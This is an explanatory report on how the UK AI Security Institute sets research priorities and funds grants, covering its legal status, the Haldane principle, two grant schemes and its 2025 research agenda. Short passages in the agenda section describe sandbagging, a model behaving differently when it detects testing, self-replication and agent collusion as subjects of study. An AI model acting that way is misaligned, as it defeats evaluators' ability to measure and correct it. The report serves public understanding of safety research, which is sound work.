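# Government AI safety institutes that write research agendas and then fund them

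## What AI safety institutes are, and who usually decides which research gets public money

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Its staff test new AI models, research how to make them safer, and share their findings with ministers, companies and other governments. The UK set up the first one in November 2023, and several countries followed. Some institutes also fund outside researchers. The fullest example is the UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). In May 2025 it published a research agenda, a list of the questions its staff think most worth studying. It then led the Alignment Project, a fund that made its first 60 awards in February 2026. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as their developers and users intend, especially once the systems are too capable for people to check directly.

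AISI therefore helps set a field's priorities and strongly influences who gets money to pursue them. Whether British research funding rules constrain this depends on what kind of body AISI is.

### An institute inside a government department

The UK institute's founding document is *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT argued that companies' own safety research followed no common standard, and that some tests involve national security and need secret knowledge that only governments hold. It also argued that governments could not make good rules for a technology they did not understand. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

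DSIT gave the institute three jobs: evaluating advanced AI systems, driving basic safety research, and sharing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. It also specified that the institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and is not responsible for a company's decision to release a model. DSIT wanted the institute to do research that universities and companies could not or would not do, and expected it to ask a broad range of partners for input on its first research agenda.

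The AI Security Institute (AISI) now has over 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In November 2026 its directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the growing risks of AI, and published the letter at his request (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, also tasks AISI with publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

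AISI is part of a government department rather than a separate public body. For most of its life it has been a directorate of DSIT. On 22 July 2026 the government announced that it would divide DSIT's functions among other departments and move AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Two months later, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) suggested that the Cabinet Office was already in charge of AISI, although AISI's website still placed the institute in DSIT at the end of November.

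On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the Secretary of State in charge of DSIT, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced a new team that would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle added that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later Kyle (2025) told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute*, that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had.

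That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 founding paper, in which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the subjects that early evaluations would probably cover, alongside misuse, weak safeguards and loss of control. Perhaps the team never did much work on bias, in which case Kyle described its practice fairly, but its written remit still narrowed. AI Now, a research institute critical of the AI industry, pointed to the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and interpreted the change as a turn towards using AI in defence and national security.

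Alignment stayed within the remit. In a statement to Parliament, Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and called the institute critical to dealing with that possibility. But the episode shows how a directorate's topics can change, since a minister removed one by announcement.

### Four decisions behind every grant

Funding research involves at least four tasks: choosing the topics, writing the call (the public invitation to apply, with its rules and criteria), judging the proposals, and monitoring the projects, which sometimes includes changing their course or ending their funding.

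Suppose a government has £5 million for research on flood warnings. Under one arrangement, the forecasting team at the national flood agency decides that flash floods are the problem, writes a call for better radar methods, picks five of the forty applications, and meets the winners every month. Under another, a minister asks for work on flash floods, a research council writes the call, a panel of university hydrologists ranks the applications, and the council's staff read the yearly reports.

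The first version is quicker, and the people reading the applications know what they were hoping for. But suppose the main problem isn't radar, and warnings fail because nobody passes them on to the villages. In the first version, the forecasting team would have to notice its own mistake. In the second, a hydrologist on the panel might notice it, but only if the call allowed applications about something other than radar. A call can decide much of the outcome before any judge sees a proposal, and so can a rule that projects must end within a year or that only universities may apply.

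Directed and open funding differ in how much choice a call leaves applicants. In directed funding, the funder chooses the topic and applicants propose ways to tackle it. In open funding, which British research councils call "responsive mode", applicants bring their own topics. The government conceded in the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills' *Government Response to the House of Lords Science & Technology Select Committee* (2010) that the line between the two is blurry, since some schemes mix both and a programme may be directed only at a high level. For example, a call for "research on floods" is barely directed, while a call for radar methods that predict flash floods an hour ahead leaves applicants little to choose except the method.

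### Three common ways to divide the decisions

| | Chooses topics | Writes the call | Judges proposals | Follows projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research council | Applicants, or the council within its budget | Council staff | Outside researchers advise; the council decides | Council staff, mostly through reports |
| Programme director | The director | The director | The director, with whatever advice he or she wants | The director, closely |
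| Department buying research | Officials who need an answer | Officials | Officials, often with outside advice | Officials, who also use the result |

Research councils rely on peer review, in which other researchers in the same field read and grade each proposal. In the UK, seven such councils are part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public body that is sponsored by a government department but sits outside the ministries. UKRI's *Our relationship with the government* describes its funding decisions as independent of government and grounded in expert evaluation. Peer review separates the people who want a topic studied from the people who grade the proposals. It works less well when a field is too new to have many experienced reviewers, or when the reviewers all share one view of what good work is.

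Under the programme director model, which is close to the opposite, a single person receives a budget and a few years, sets an ambitious goal, and picks the teams to reach it. The American defence research agency DARPA made the model famous, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) adopted it. Funders who work this way accept that one person's judgement will sometimes be badly wrong so that they can back risky projects that a committee would have rejected.

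Finally, departments buy research much as they buy other services. Victor Rothschild, a government adviser, gave the classic British statement of this approach in a 1971 report that recommended a "customer-contractor" principle. In The Spectator's summary (1971), the customer names the work, the contractor tries to deliver it, and the customer pays. Rothschild wanted to move large sums from the research councils to departments, which would use the money to commission research, at first from the same councils. The proposal caused a long dispute. The historical study *Rothschild reversed* explains that he meant the rule only for applied research, which aims at a practical product, process or method, and not for research that seeks knowledge for its own sake.

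Legally, AISI is a customer in Rothschild's sense, a part of government that pays for work it wants. But it fits that role only loosely, because a customer is supposed to know what it is ordering, and much of the work in alignment consists of finding out what to ask for. AISI also employs researchers who study the same problems as the people it funds, which makes it look more like a programme director with a large staff.

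### The Haldane principle, and whether it covers AISI

The Haldane principle is the British idea that ministers may set research budgets but should leave the choice of projects to researchers. The usual account traces it to Richard Haldane, a former lord chancellor whose committee on the machinery of government reported in 1918.

The Haldane principle differs somewhat from what Haldane proposed. Edgerton (2018) observed in *Haldane principle's centenary is a good time to bury its myth* that the secretary of the UK's main research council published a history of the council in 1962 without mentioning the principle, because nobody had yet invented it. According to an article in Science in Parliament (2013), Haldane's report argued that departments should commission their own research to inform policy, with "general research" under a separate ministry. On that account, a department that pays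 for research on AI risk is doing roughly what Haldane recommended.

The modern version of the principle dates from December 2010, when David Willetts, then the science minister, clarified it for Parliament. Under Willetts (2010), ministers decide how much to spend on science overall and how to divide it between the research councils and other funders, but they should never decide which projects or researchers get the money. For national priorities, such as an ageing population or energy supply, ministers may ask the councils how they could contribute, and the councils then choose the projects and people. Willetts also stated an exception that settles most of the question about AISI. The principle "does not apply to the research budgets of Government Departments", because that money supports the departments' own policies.

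Seven years later Parliament put the principle into law. Ministers presented this as a historic first in the UK government's *Higher Education and Research Bill Amendments Tabled Ahead of Lords Report Stage* (2017), and the result is section 103 of the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017*. The section defines the principle as the idea that

> decisions on individual research proposals are best taken following an evaluation

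of their quality and likely impact, "such as a peer review process".

The duty attached to that definition is narrow. It applies when the Secretary of State makes a grant to UKRI, sets the grant's terms, or gives UKRI a direction about spending it, and it covers only money for the research councils' work. The Secretary of State must "have regard to" the principle, which means weighing it but not necessarily following it.

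So the Act does not bind every public body that funds research. Strictly, it binds the minister in dealings with UKRI, not UKRI itself. Ministers can also fund research directly under a separate power, which section 103 does not mention. A grant that AISI makes from its department's budget therefore falls outside the Act, and Willetts' statement also excludes it as a matter of policy. The move to the Cabinet Office does not change this, because the Cabinet Office is also a department. If a research council and AISI funded a scheme jointly, the minister's duty would apply to the grant that supplied the council's share, but not to AISI's share.

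This gap is easy to overstate, because the statutory principle is weaker than its reputation. It covers individual proposals, the third of the four decisions, and leaves the choice of topics almost untouched. The *Higher Education and Research Act 2017* allows the Secretary of State to direct UKRI on how to allocate or spend its grant, and UKRI must comply. The Act forbids conditions framed around particular programmes of research, but only for money that goes through Research England, the part of UKRI that funds English universities as institutions. A minister could ask the research councils to spend more on AI safety, and could probably direct them to.

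The Act is also vaguer than Willetts about who judges proposals. Willetts wanted decisions taken "by researchers themselves through peer review", while the Act requires an evaluation and gives peer review as an example. An institute like AISI could voluntarily meet that standard by putting proposals before a competent panel. Section 103 does not oblige it to do so, and an applicant who thought the panel too close to the institute could not rely on that section to complain.

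AISI and its partners therefore choose most of the safeguards on AISI's grants themselves. There is a serious case for leaving them that freedom. Alignment is a young field, and the people who know which questions matter are often the ones who can recognise a good proposal. An institute that makes all four decisions can act quickly, fund projects that fit together, and change course when a new model undermines its assumptions. But if its staff have misjudged what makes AI dangerous, the same mistake can shape the agenda, the call for proposals, the choice of winners and the assessment of the results. Researchers who need money will learn to describe their work in the institute's terms, and those who disagree with the agenda may not apply, which leaves the institute with less evidence that it is wrong. What does the public gain and lose when one institute makes all four decisions, and how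 much can outside experts do to correct its mistakes?

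## 2024 to March 2025: the UK institute's first two grant schemes

AISI announced its first grants a year before it published a research agenda. On 22 May 2024 Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, told the AI Seoul Summit that the UK would spend £8.5 million on research into protecting society from AI risks such as deepfakes and cyberattacks. According to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*, Christopher Summerfield, an AISI research director, and Shahar Avin, an AI safety researcher joining AISI on secondment, would lead the programme.

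### Why the first scheme left the models alone

AISI at first called the scheme "fast grants". The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) explained that its staff had so far studied how people could misuse AI models and how models could cause accidental harm, but that the danger also depends on the systems and infrastructure around a model. A chatbot that gets one drug dose in a thousand wrong is a minor hazard to someone who checks the answer, but it can kill people in a hospital whose pharmacists have stopped checking doses. A slightly better chatbot might even make things worse there, because the pharmacists would trust it more.

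AISI called this field systemic AI safety. The AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* uses AI-generated misinformation to show what was in scope. Projects could help people to trust genuine content even when much AI output is unreliable, but training a model to make fewer factual errors was out of scope. Most alignment research tries to change the models, so on paper it was ineligible for AISI's first scheme.

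Within that boundary, applicants had a wide choice of topics. AISI gave 15 examples, five that cut across the economy and ten that each concerned one area, such as education or transport. One was how insurers could price rare but enormous catastrophes. Another was whether AI could make several transport systems fail at once. Staff said they had surely missed important problems, and invited people who had one in mind to apply.

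AISI left so much open because it was using the grants to find out what its priorities should be. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic Safety Grants*, the official listing for applicants, gave the first goal as to "crowdsource ideas" about the challenges AI would pose. The second was to build a research community, partly by funding groups that AISI had "little awareness of or so far underestimated". The AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* also described mapping the priority areas of research as part of the work. For alignment, AISI later published an agenda before it issued a call.

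Asking for proposals first helps a funder that worries about its own blind spots, because several hundred teams will describe the problems they think matter, and the funder can learn even from the proposals it rejects. But AISI still set some of the terms. It wanted work on the next two to five years and was less interested in highly advanced AI that might take much longer to arrive. It also favoured "concrete, actionable" approaches, which is awkward for researchers who think nobody understands the problem well enough to act yet. The first question on its list, about which parts of society advanced AI is most likely to affect, cited a 2018 paper by Avin and colleagues, so the open call also reflected what its writers had read.

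### Who judged the systemic safety grants

The call opened on 15 October 2024. The previous government had announced the scheme, and Labour kept it after winning that year's general election, as Computer Weekly reported in *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. The first phase was worth £4 million, enough for 20 one-year grants at the maximum of £200,000. The rest of the £8.5 million would follow in later phases, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*.

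In May, AISI named its partners as UKRI and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. In October it named two parts of UKRI instead: the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and Innovate UK, which funds innovation in business. The Turing Institute was no longer a partner and later won one of the grants. It may have left because helping to run a competition it planned to enter would have been a conflict of interest.

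According to the AI Safety Institute's guidance for applicants, *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), EPSRC and Innovate UK ran the peer review and handled the awards on AISI's behalf, while AISI made the final decision. UKRI paid the winners under its standard terms, and its rules also shaped who could apply. Each project needed a UK-based lead from a university, company, charity or public body. Partners abroad could receive up to 30% of the money.

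The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports more than 300 applications. Over 150 reviewers, all from outside AISI and UKRI, cut them to 82. An outside panel chaired by Siân John, a member of EPSRC and chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group, then assessed the 82 on merit and potential impact. AISI picked 20, about a quarter of the shortlist and less than 7% of all applications.

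AISI and its partners had also reserved the right to choose part of the shortlist by lottery. Funders sometimes do this when reviewers can identify the best and worst proposals but cannot reliably rank those in between. AISI did not mention a lottery when it announced the results, so the partners may never have used one.

The outside panel could block a proposal that AISI liked, because AISI chose from a list the panel had already cut, but it could not make AISI fund anything. AISI had said that it would base its choice on the panel's recommendations and the programme's objectives, which left it a lot of discretion. If the panel recommended 20 projects and AISI accepted them all, the panel in effect made the awards, but if it recommended 50, AISI did. In its announcement, AISI named the chair and the winners but not the other panel members, and it gave no ranking, so nobody outside the process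 can tell which happened.

Even so, the process came close to the 2017 Act's standard for judging proposals. It was also fairly quick, with three months planned between the opening of the call and a decision in mid-January 2025. Projects were due to start on 5 February, and in early March the AI Security Institute reported on its grants page that all 20 were under way. Most of the delay came before AISI opened the call for its "fast grants", almost five months after the Seoul announcement.

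### What the winners studied, and the second phase

Universities led 17 of the 20 projects. The other three leads were the Turing Institute, the healthcare AI company Newton's Tree, and the research centre of Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive.

Six of the 20 project titles concern AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A team at Oxford proposed to test and certify agents that operate a computer. Researchers at Leeds looked at agents that make decisions in telecom networks, and groups at Edinburgh and King's College London studied how agents cooperate and compete. One worry behind such work is that agents might learn to collude without being designed to.

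Other winners studied people and institutions. Gina Neff at Queen Mary University of London led a project on what workplaces need to counter AI risks. Carl Macrae at Nottingham wanted to develop ways of investigating AI incidents and learning from them. The Turing Institute's team examined how AI-made disinformation could feed public disorder during a security incident. Other projects covered judges' use of AI, smart wearables, software that works out where someone took a photograph, and artificial data for training self-driving cars. No project title mentions insurance, food, water or energy, which were all on AISI's list of examples.

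One award seems to conflict with the call, which had excluded work on changing the AI system itself. Nick Hawes, a roboticist, and Ruth Chang, a philosopher, both at Oxford, won a grant to study how AI should handle hard choices, where neither option is better but the two are not equally good. AISI described the work as improving AI decision theory so that AI systems make "safer and more aligned choices", which sounds like changing the system. Apparently AISI was willing to relax its boundary for a proposal that it and the reviewers liked.

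AISI expected the projects to produce "crucial insights" within 12 months, by early 2026. The grant terms required the winners to make every reasonable effort to spread what they learned and to release any software under an open-source licence. But AISI's page on the awards lists only the 20 teams' names, organisations and titles, so an outsider who wants to know what the £4 million bought has to follow each project separately.

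AISI would judge the first phase a success if it identified promising directions for larger grants in a second phase and if the grantees came to share an understanding of the field. AISI may well have partly achieved the second aim, because it required grantees to attend regular meetings and present work in progress.

The larger grants do not appear to have followed. The government had said in Seoul that the most promising proposals would become longer projects, and AISI had told applicants that it would draw on the first phase when funding the second. But by March 2025 its grants page described the scheme's objectives in the past tense and gave no date for another round, and AISI's later calls were for other funds. It is unclear what happened to the remaining £4.5 million. AISI may have moved some of it into the Challenge Fund, which had £5 million and covered some of the same subjects,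 but the government presented that as a new fund and did not connect the two budgets. If the second phase never took place, AISI did not carry out the most open part of its plan, which was to let applicants' ideas shape the larger grants.

### The Challenge Fund

AISI opened the Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025, less than three weeks after changing its name. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* stressed national security, public trust and faster adoption of AI. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £200,000. Universities and non-profits anywhere in the world could apply. The systemic grants had required a UK lead but had also accepted companies.

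My Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund*, a listing for researchers, names the four priority areas:

- safeguards, which stop people from misusing a model or tricking it into breaking its rules;
- control, which means ways to monitor an AI system and intervene even when it acts on its own;
- alignment;
- societal resilience, which continued the theme of the systemic grants, for example by asking what happens when AI fails in banks, hospitals or energy grids.

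The first three restored much of what the systemic call had left out. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, named alignment and human oversight as two of the key open questions in technical AI safety. AISI had not yet published its research agenda, but it had a document describing the priority areas and pointed applicants to "Problem Books and Research Statements" for the kinds of work it wanted. The Challenge Fund was therefore more directed than the systemic grants, though it also welcomed proposals on other topics within AISI's remit.

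Applications went through two stages. Researchers first sent an eligibility statement and an expression of interest, a short outline that AISI used to choose a shortlist. Each shortlisted team then wrote a full application with help from a Research Sponsor, a member of AISI's staff. AISI wanted research that had a clear route to practical impact and would not happen without the grant.

The government promised to announce successful projects within 12 weeks of opening the fund, which would have been by 28 May. AISI's own timetable allowed up to 30 weeks, with up to 12 for staff to answer an expression of interest, four to six for applicants to write the full application, and up to 12 more for the decision. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* reported the promise as a decision within 12 weeks of submission, which matches AISI's limit for each of its two review stages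 but not for the whole process.

In June, after the 12 weeks had passed, AISI was still asking for applications. Its *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* reported over a hundred so far and mentioned no winners. The systemic grants had drawn three times as many in six weeks, from a smaller pool of eligible countries. One explanation is that applicants had little reason to hurry without a near deadline. Another is that AISI had planned to pay most grantees only at the end of a project, after its staff had approved a final report. A small charity would have had to cover up to £200,000 of salaries and computing until then, and risk AISI rejecting the report. Applicants complained about this and other things, and AISI switched to monthly payments in arrears.

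At the same time, AISI rewrote the priority areas to fit its newly published research agenda, and encouraged people to read the new version before applying or reapplying. A team that applied in March had therefore worked from a different description than a team that applied in July, although both were competing for the same £5 million. The four broad areas probably covered most of the same ground before and after, but this was the first time AISI's agenda had changed the terms of a call, and the call was already open.

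The fund closed on 1 August 2025, according to a notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's website for public contracts. The notice gives 1 April 2026 as both the start date and the end date, which looks like a placeholder. AISI does not appear to have published who received awards, how much they received or how many of the four areas were funded, though it may have made awards without announcing them.

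### What changed without the research council

| | Systemic safety grants | Challenge Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses topics | AISI set a broad theme, and applicants could propose their own topics | AISI set four priority areas, and applicants could propose others |
| Writes the call | AISI, with advice from UKRI and outside researchers | AISI |
| Judges proposals | Outside reviewers, then an outside panel; AISI decides | AISI; its grants page mentions no outside judges |
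| Follows projects | Programme officers from AISI and EPSRC, with regular meetings | AISI, through progress meetings and performance measures |

EPSRC and Innovate UK had no announced role in the Challenge Fund. AISI made the final decision in both schemes, but in the earlier scheme, 150 outside reviewers first read the proposals and a panel compared the best of them. The public description of the Challenge Fund included no such stage. AISI may have privately asked outsiders for advice, but applicants had no way to know who they were or how much their advice counted.

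AISI's staff also helped improve proposals, which can make it harder to judge them impartially. Someone who has spent five weeks improving a proposal will probably want it to succeed. This matters less if other people decide which proposals to fund, but AISI did not explain on its page whether the Research Sponsors took part in that decision.

These two schemes give little support to the usual argument for doing everything in-house, which is speed. The scheme with 150 outside reviewers was scheduled to reach decisions in three months, and its projects were running soon afterwards. AISI allowed up to seven months for the scheme it ran alone.

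Expertise is a better argument for AISI handling grants alone. Few people worked on AI control in early 2025, and AISI employed some of them. A research council would have struggled to find enough reviewers who knew the subject and had not applied for a grant themselves. But expertise does not explain why AISI would handle societal resilience alone, since it had just found a large pool of reviewers for that subject.

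UKRI's absence is not the only possible explanation for the differences between the two schemes. The institute's name, public emphasis, topics and range of eligible countries all changed within a few months, and any of these changes could have affected how AISI ran the fund. For instance, UKRI's eligibility rules would have been a poor fit for a fund that let a university in Toronto or Nairobi apply on its own. The two bodies worked together again in July 2025, when AISI launched the Alignment Project with UKRI among its backers.

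## May 2025: the UK institute publishes its research agenda

AISI published its research agenda on 6 May 2025, while the Challenge Fund was still taking applications. In a briefing by the technology trade body techUK, *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), Peter Kyle called the agenda the first account of how the institute's work protected national security. Jade Leung, then AISI's chief technology officer, added that AISI wanted to share its thinking where possible and to "galvanise other research bodies".

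The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* covers six kinds of risk, two lines of work on measurement, and research on solutions. AISI presented it as a snapshot of current priorities, and much of it describes what its teams were already doing. It doesn't rank the topics or give a budget for any of them, so readers can't tell whether AISI spends more on cyberattacks than on manipulation.

### Risks, measurement and solutions

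| Risk domain | What could go wrong | An example of AISI's work or plans |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | People use AI to attack computer systems | Compare how well less skilled people complete hacking tasks with AI and with only the internet |
| Dual-use science | People misuse AI that is good at scientific work | AISI withheld the details |
| Criminal misuse | People use AI to commit other crimes | Ask models for help with crimes such as embezzlement, and count how often they give it |
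| Autonomous systems | AI takes harmful action without meaningful human oversight | Test the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet |
| Societal resilience | Wide use of AI destabilises the economy or public services | Track how businesses and individuals use AI, and where they rely on it too much |
| Human influence | AI manipulates or deceives people | Run a game in which a detective questions a player, human or AI, who may be lying |

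The autonomous systems team also planned to study sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A model might hide an ability whenever it detects a test, or misbehave only when it sees evidence that testing is over. It might also misbehave so rarely that a few hundred trials would miss it.

Two other teams work on measurement itself. Science of Evaluations checks the claims that AISI and others make about models. Long tests are expensive, so evaluators often have only a few runs to go on. If a model passes a hacking task three times out of five, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. AISI was exploring hierarchical Bayesian modelling, a statistical method that narrows such estimates by also using the model's results on related tasks.

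Capabilities Post-Training deals with a different source of error, which is that a model can look weak because the tester used it badly. The team writes better prompts, adds tools and trains models further to find out how much the models can do. When the agenda came out, AISI reported that the team's agent had the best result on Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks.

The work on solutions covers safeguards, control and alignment. The safeguards team attacks the protections that companies build into their models, to find weaknesses before criminals do. It found that leading models complied surprisingly often with malicious requests even when nobody had tried to trick them. For alignment, AISI concentrated at first on making very capable systems honest. Its alignment team derives research problems from draft safety arguments.

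### Three tests for a priority

AISI named three things it looks for when choosing topics:

- risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security;
- risks that the most advanced AI makes particularly worse;
- solutions that a government-backed research organisation is best placed to deliver.

It listed these three among "several factors", but did not name the others, say how much each factor counted, or say whether a topic had to meet all three.

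Cyber misuse passes easily. An attack on a power grid or a hospital network could hurt a great many people. AISI's planned comparison of people working with and without AI would directly measure how much AI helps them. AISI later reported that the length of hacking tasks models can complete alone was doubling every few months. AISI also has clear advantages as a government body, because it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, and tests many models before their public release.

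AISI left out bias, a plausible topic that, on a strict reading, fails two of the three tests. Suppose thousands of employers buy a model that ranks job applicants, and it marks down people with foreign-sounding names. The harm would be widespread, and severe for anyone it kept out of work. But much older and simpler software can do the same thing, so the most advanced AI does not obviously make the problem worse. A university could also test for it by submitting pairs of identical CVs under different names.

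A strict reading would also exclude parts of the agenda. Under societal resilience, AISI listed overreliance on AI and changes in the labour market, which may depend more on how many people use AI than on how advanced it is. If AISI treats scale of use as a reason to study those subjects, it could also treat it as a reason to study bias.

AISI's tests therefore don't explain the omission by themselves. A simpler explanation is that ministers had already ruled bias out in February. In the same press release, the UK government named child sexual abuse images as a subject for the new criminal misuse team. In May, criminal misuse was one of the six domains, and AISI described abuse images as an emerging area it was exploring. AISI also admitted it was uncertain which crimes AI would make more common. That uncertainty is a good reason to do the research, but it means AISI adopted the domain before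 knowing how well it met AISI's own tests.

The preference for work that suits a government body is also an odd criterion for grants. If AISI is best placed to do something, it is not clear why it should pay a university to do it. Perhaps AISI meant that government is best placed to organise the work, including by funding it, but it did not explain this in the agenda.

### Consultation, and what AISI withheld

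AISI expected its topics to change. It began every list of future research by saying it might add topics "through consultation with subject matter experts and informed by government priorities". It also promised to gather input from governments, society and the national security community on new risks.

AISI wrote very little about who had influenced the agenda. Nearly all the partners it named are government bodies, such as the National Cyber Security Centre, the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It mentioned regular discussions with AI developers and "the broader research community" about controlling AI systems, but named no academic or campaigning group that had commented on the agenda. The AI Security Institute's *About* page lists Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, as a member of its advisory board, but AISI has not said whether the board reviewed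 the agenda.

AISI does not appear to have held an open consultation. A department that holds one normally publishes its questions and later summarises the replies, but *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute's list of its posts since early 2024, contains no request for comments on a draft. AISI also does not seem to have published a list of the people it consulted or a record of the topics it rejected. It may well have asked many experts in private, and some of its staff came from the universities and companies it would have asked. In 2023 DSIT expected the institute to seek input on its first agenda from a broad range of partners, but nobody outside can check how far it did.

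AISI had one large source of outside ideas in the applications for the systemic safety grants, whose winners it announced a month before the agenda. The agenda listed societal resilience, the domain closest to those grants, as a new activity for 2025. The applications may have influenced that choice, but AISI did not mention them.

AISI also wrote that it could not publish the full scope of its methods and objectives in the agenda because the work is sensitive. It defined dual-use science in one sentence and said it would give no details. Elsewhere it mentioned chemical and biological risks, which are presumably the main part of that domain.

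There is good reason for this secrecy, since a detailed list of the pathogen-making steps that models can already help with would be useful to someone trying to make one. But the general warning covers every domain, which makes the agenda harder to criticise because outsiders can't tell whether AISI rejected a missing topic, overlooked it or is working on it in secret.

### From a list of topics to a way of directing money

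AISI described three ways its research should have an effect: informing officials, shaping international standards, and helping AI companies make their models safer. None of them involves grants. The agenda mentions funding under solutions, where AISI wrote that it would "drive academic, non-profit, and industry research through problem books and grants". A problem book sets out open questions for outside researchers to work on.

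AISI also hoped that publishing the agenda would "motivate support and funding across this research field". The agenda could therefore influence how other funders spend their money as well as how AISI awards its own grants, and the other funders' money could easily be the larger sum. In June 2026 AISI had £66 million a year for all its work and said it could mobilise more than £15 million in grants. A charity or research council without its own AI specialists might reasonably adopt AISI's priorities, including any mistaken ones. But publishing the priorities at least lets critics object before the money goes out.

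The day after the agenda came out, the alignment team at the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *UK AISI's Alignment Team* that it planned to find experts who were not yet working on alignment and pay them to solve parts of the problem. By June, AISI had rewritten the priority areas of its Challenge Fund to match the agenda. The Alignment Project, which opened in July, had a separate list, AISI's *Our priority research areas*.

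AISI had already described much of this approach in a March post, *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*. That post covered only misuse and loss of control, and pointed researchers to the Challenge Fund. AISI wanted to break alignment into smaller problems and then "funnel resources and energy" into them, drawing on universities and industry.

The two texts overlap heavily on safeguards, where AISI reused whole sentences. On alignment they differ more. In March AISI was "especially excited about funding" a fairly wide range of work:

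- ways to judge answers that are too complex for people to check;
- interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as a way to rule out the worst behaviour;
- ways to get a model's best performance when it helps people supervise other AI systems;
- new tests of alignment methods;
- using AI to do some of the alignment research.

The May agenda made honesty the alignment team's main goal, to be reached through mathematical guarantees backed by experiments. The March document, eight weeks earlier, had not mentioned honesty. The agenda kept most of the March topics, but it treated interpretability as a tool for other problems rather than a problem in its own right.

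The change makes sense if the March post was mainly for applicants and the agenda mainly described the team's own plans. AISI also expected to broaden its alignment work as it found promising alternatives. Still, a researcher who studies the inside of models would have found the March post more encouraging than the May agenda.

### What has changed since

AISI does not appear to have published a second agenda. The May 2025 agenda is the only one in its list of posts, which runs to 26 October 2026. On 30 November, AISI's website still linked to the agenda from the page with the directors' letter to the Prime Minister.

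There is little sign that AISI made unannounced edits to the agenda. Whittaker's *UK AI Security Institute Research Agenda published*, a law firm's summary, quoted the six domains and the passage on problem books and grants, and AISI had not changed either by June 2026. The June text also still included a promise of a draft safety argument for an alignment method called debate, although the alignment team had published that draft on 8 May 2025, two days after the agenda.

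The AI Security Institute's work has changed more than its agenda has. In December 2025 it published its approach to AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which it had only been exploring in May. In February 2026 it reported on a pilot study of how much AI raises workers' productivity, done alongside a new government unit on the future of work. In October 2026 its jobs page listed a single team for cyber and autonomous systems, which had been separate domains. It was also more open about biology by then, with a team called Chem/Bio and a study, published that month, of whether AI agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited information.

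The AI Security Institute came closest to an update on 12 October 2026, when it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. The institute argued that progress had outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that dangers now emerged earlier, while a company was still developing a model. It also set out the practices and controls it considered most urgent. These were recommendations for AI companies, so they do not replace a list of research questions.

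On the same day, ministers announced new research priorities in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government said that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. It also promised support for AI verification, which means checking claims about how companies have built and tested their systems. The 2025 agenda has no section on either subject.

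Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, want AISI to write a new research agenda with ARIA, the agency that gives programme directors their own budgets. The agenda would cover verification, tools that identify and trace AI agents, or both. But they warn AISI against "becoming a research funder", because that could overstretch its technical staff. AISI had already been giving grants for more than a year and a half. Under their plan, AISI would help choose the topics and ARIA would presumably choose and pay the researchers, whereas AISI now does both.

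## How the institute's alignment team derives research problems from safety arguments

The AI Security Institute's agenda set out three loose tests for choosing priorities, but its alignment team followed a more explicit procedure. In a post on 7 May 2025, the team argued that researchers struggle to see which alignment problems matter most because the value of one result often depends on other people's work. For example, a theorem about a training method is of little use if nobody can run the method cheaply. Researchers therefore tend to pick elegant or tractable problems and neglect others that the whole effort needs.

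The team's answer was to write down the argument a developer would one day have to make for a system's safety, and then look for the holes in it. The method has five steps:

1. Choose a promising approach to alignment.
2. Sketch a safety case for a system trained that way.
3. Find the claims that lack support.
4. Restate each gap as a problem in an established field, such as complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires.
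5. Recruit and fund experts in that field.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Nobody can yet write a convincing one for an AI system that outperforms the people overseeing it, so the team writes sketches in which much of the evidence is hypothetical. A sketch breaks one large claim into smaller ones until each depends on something a person could prove or measure.

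### Debate as the starting point

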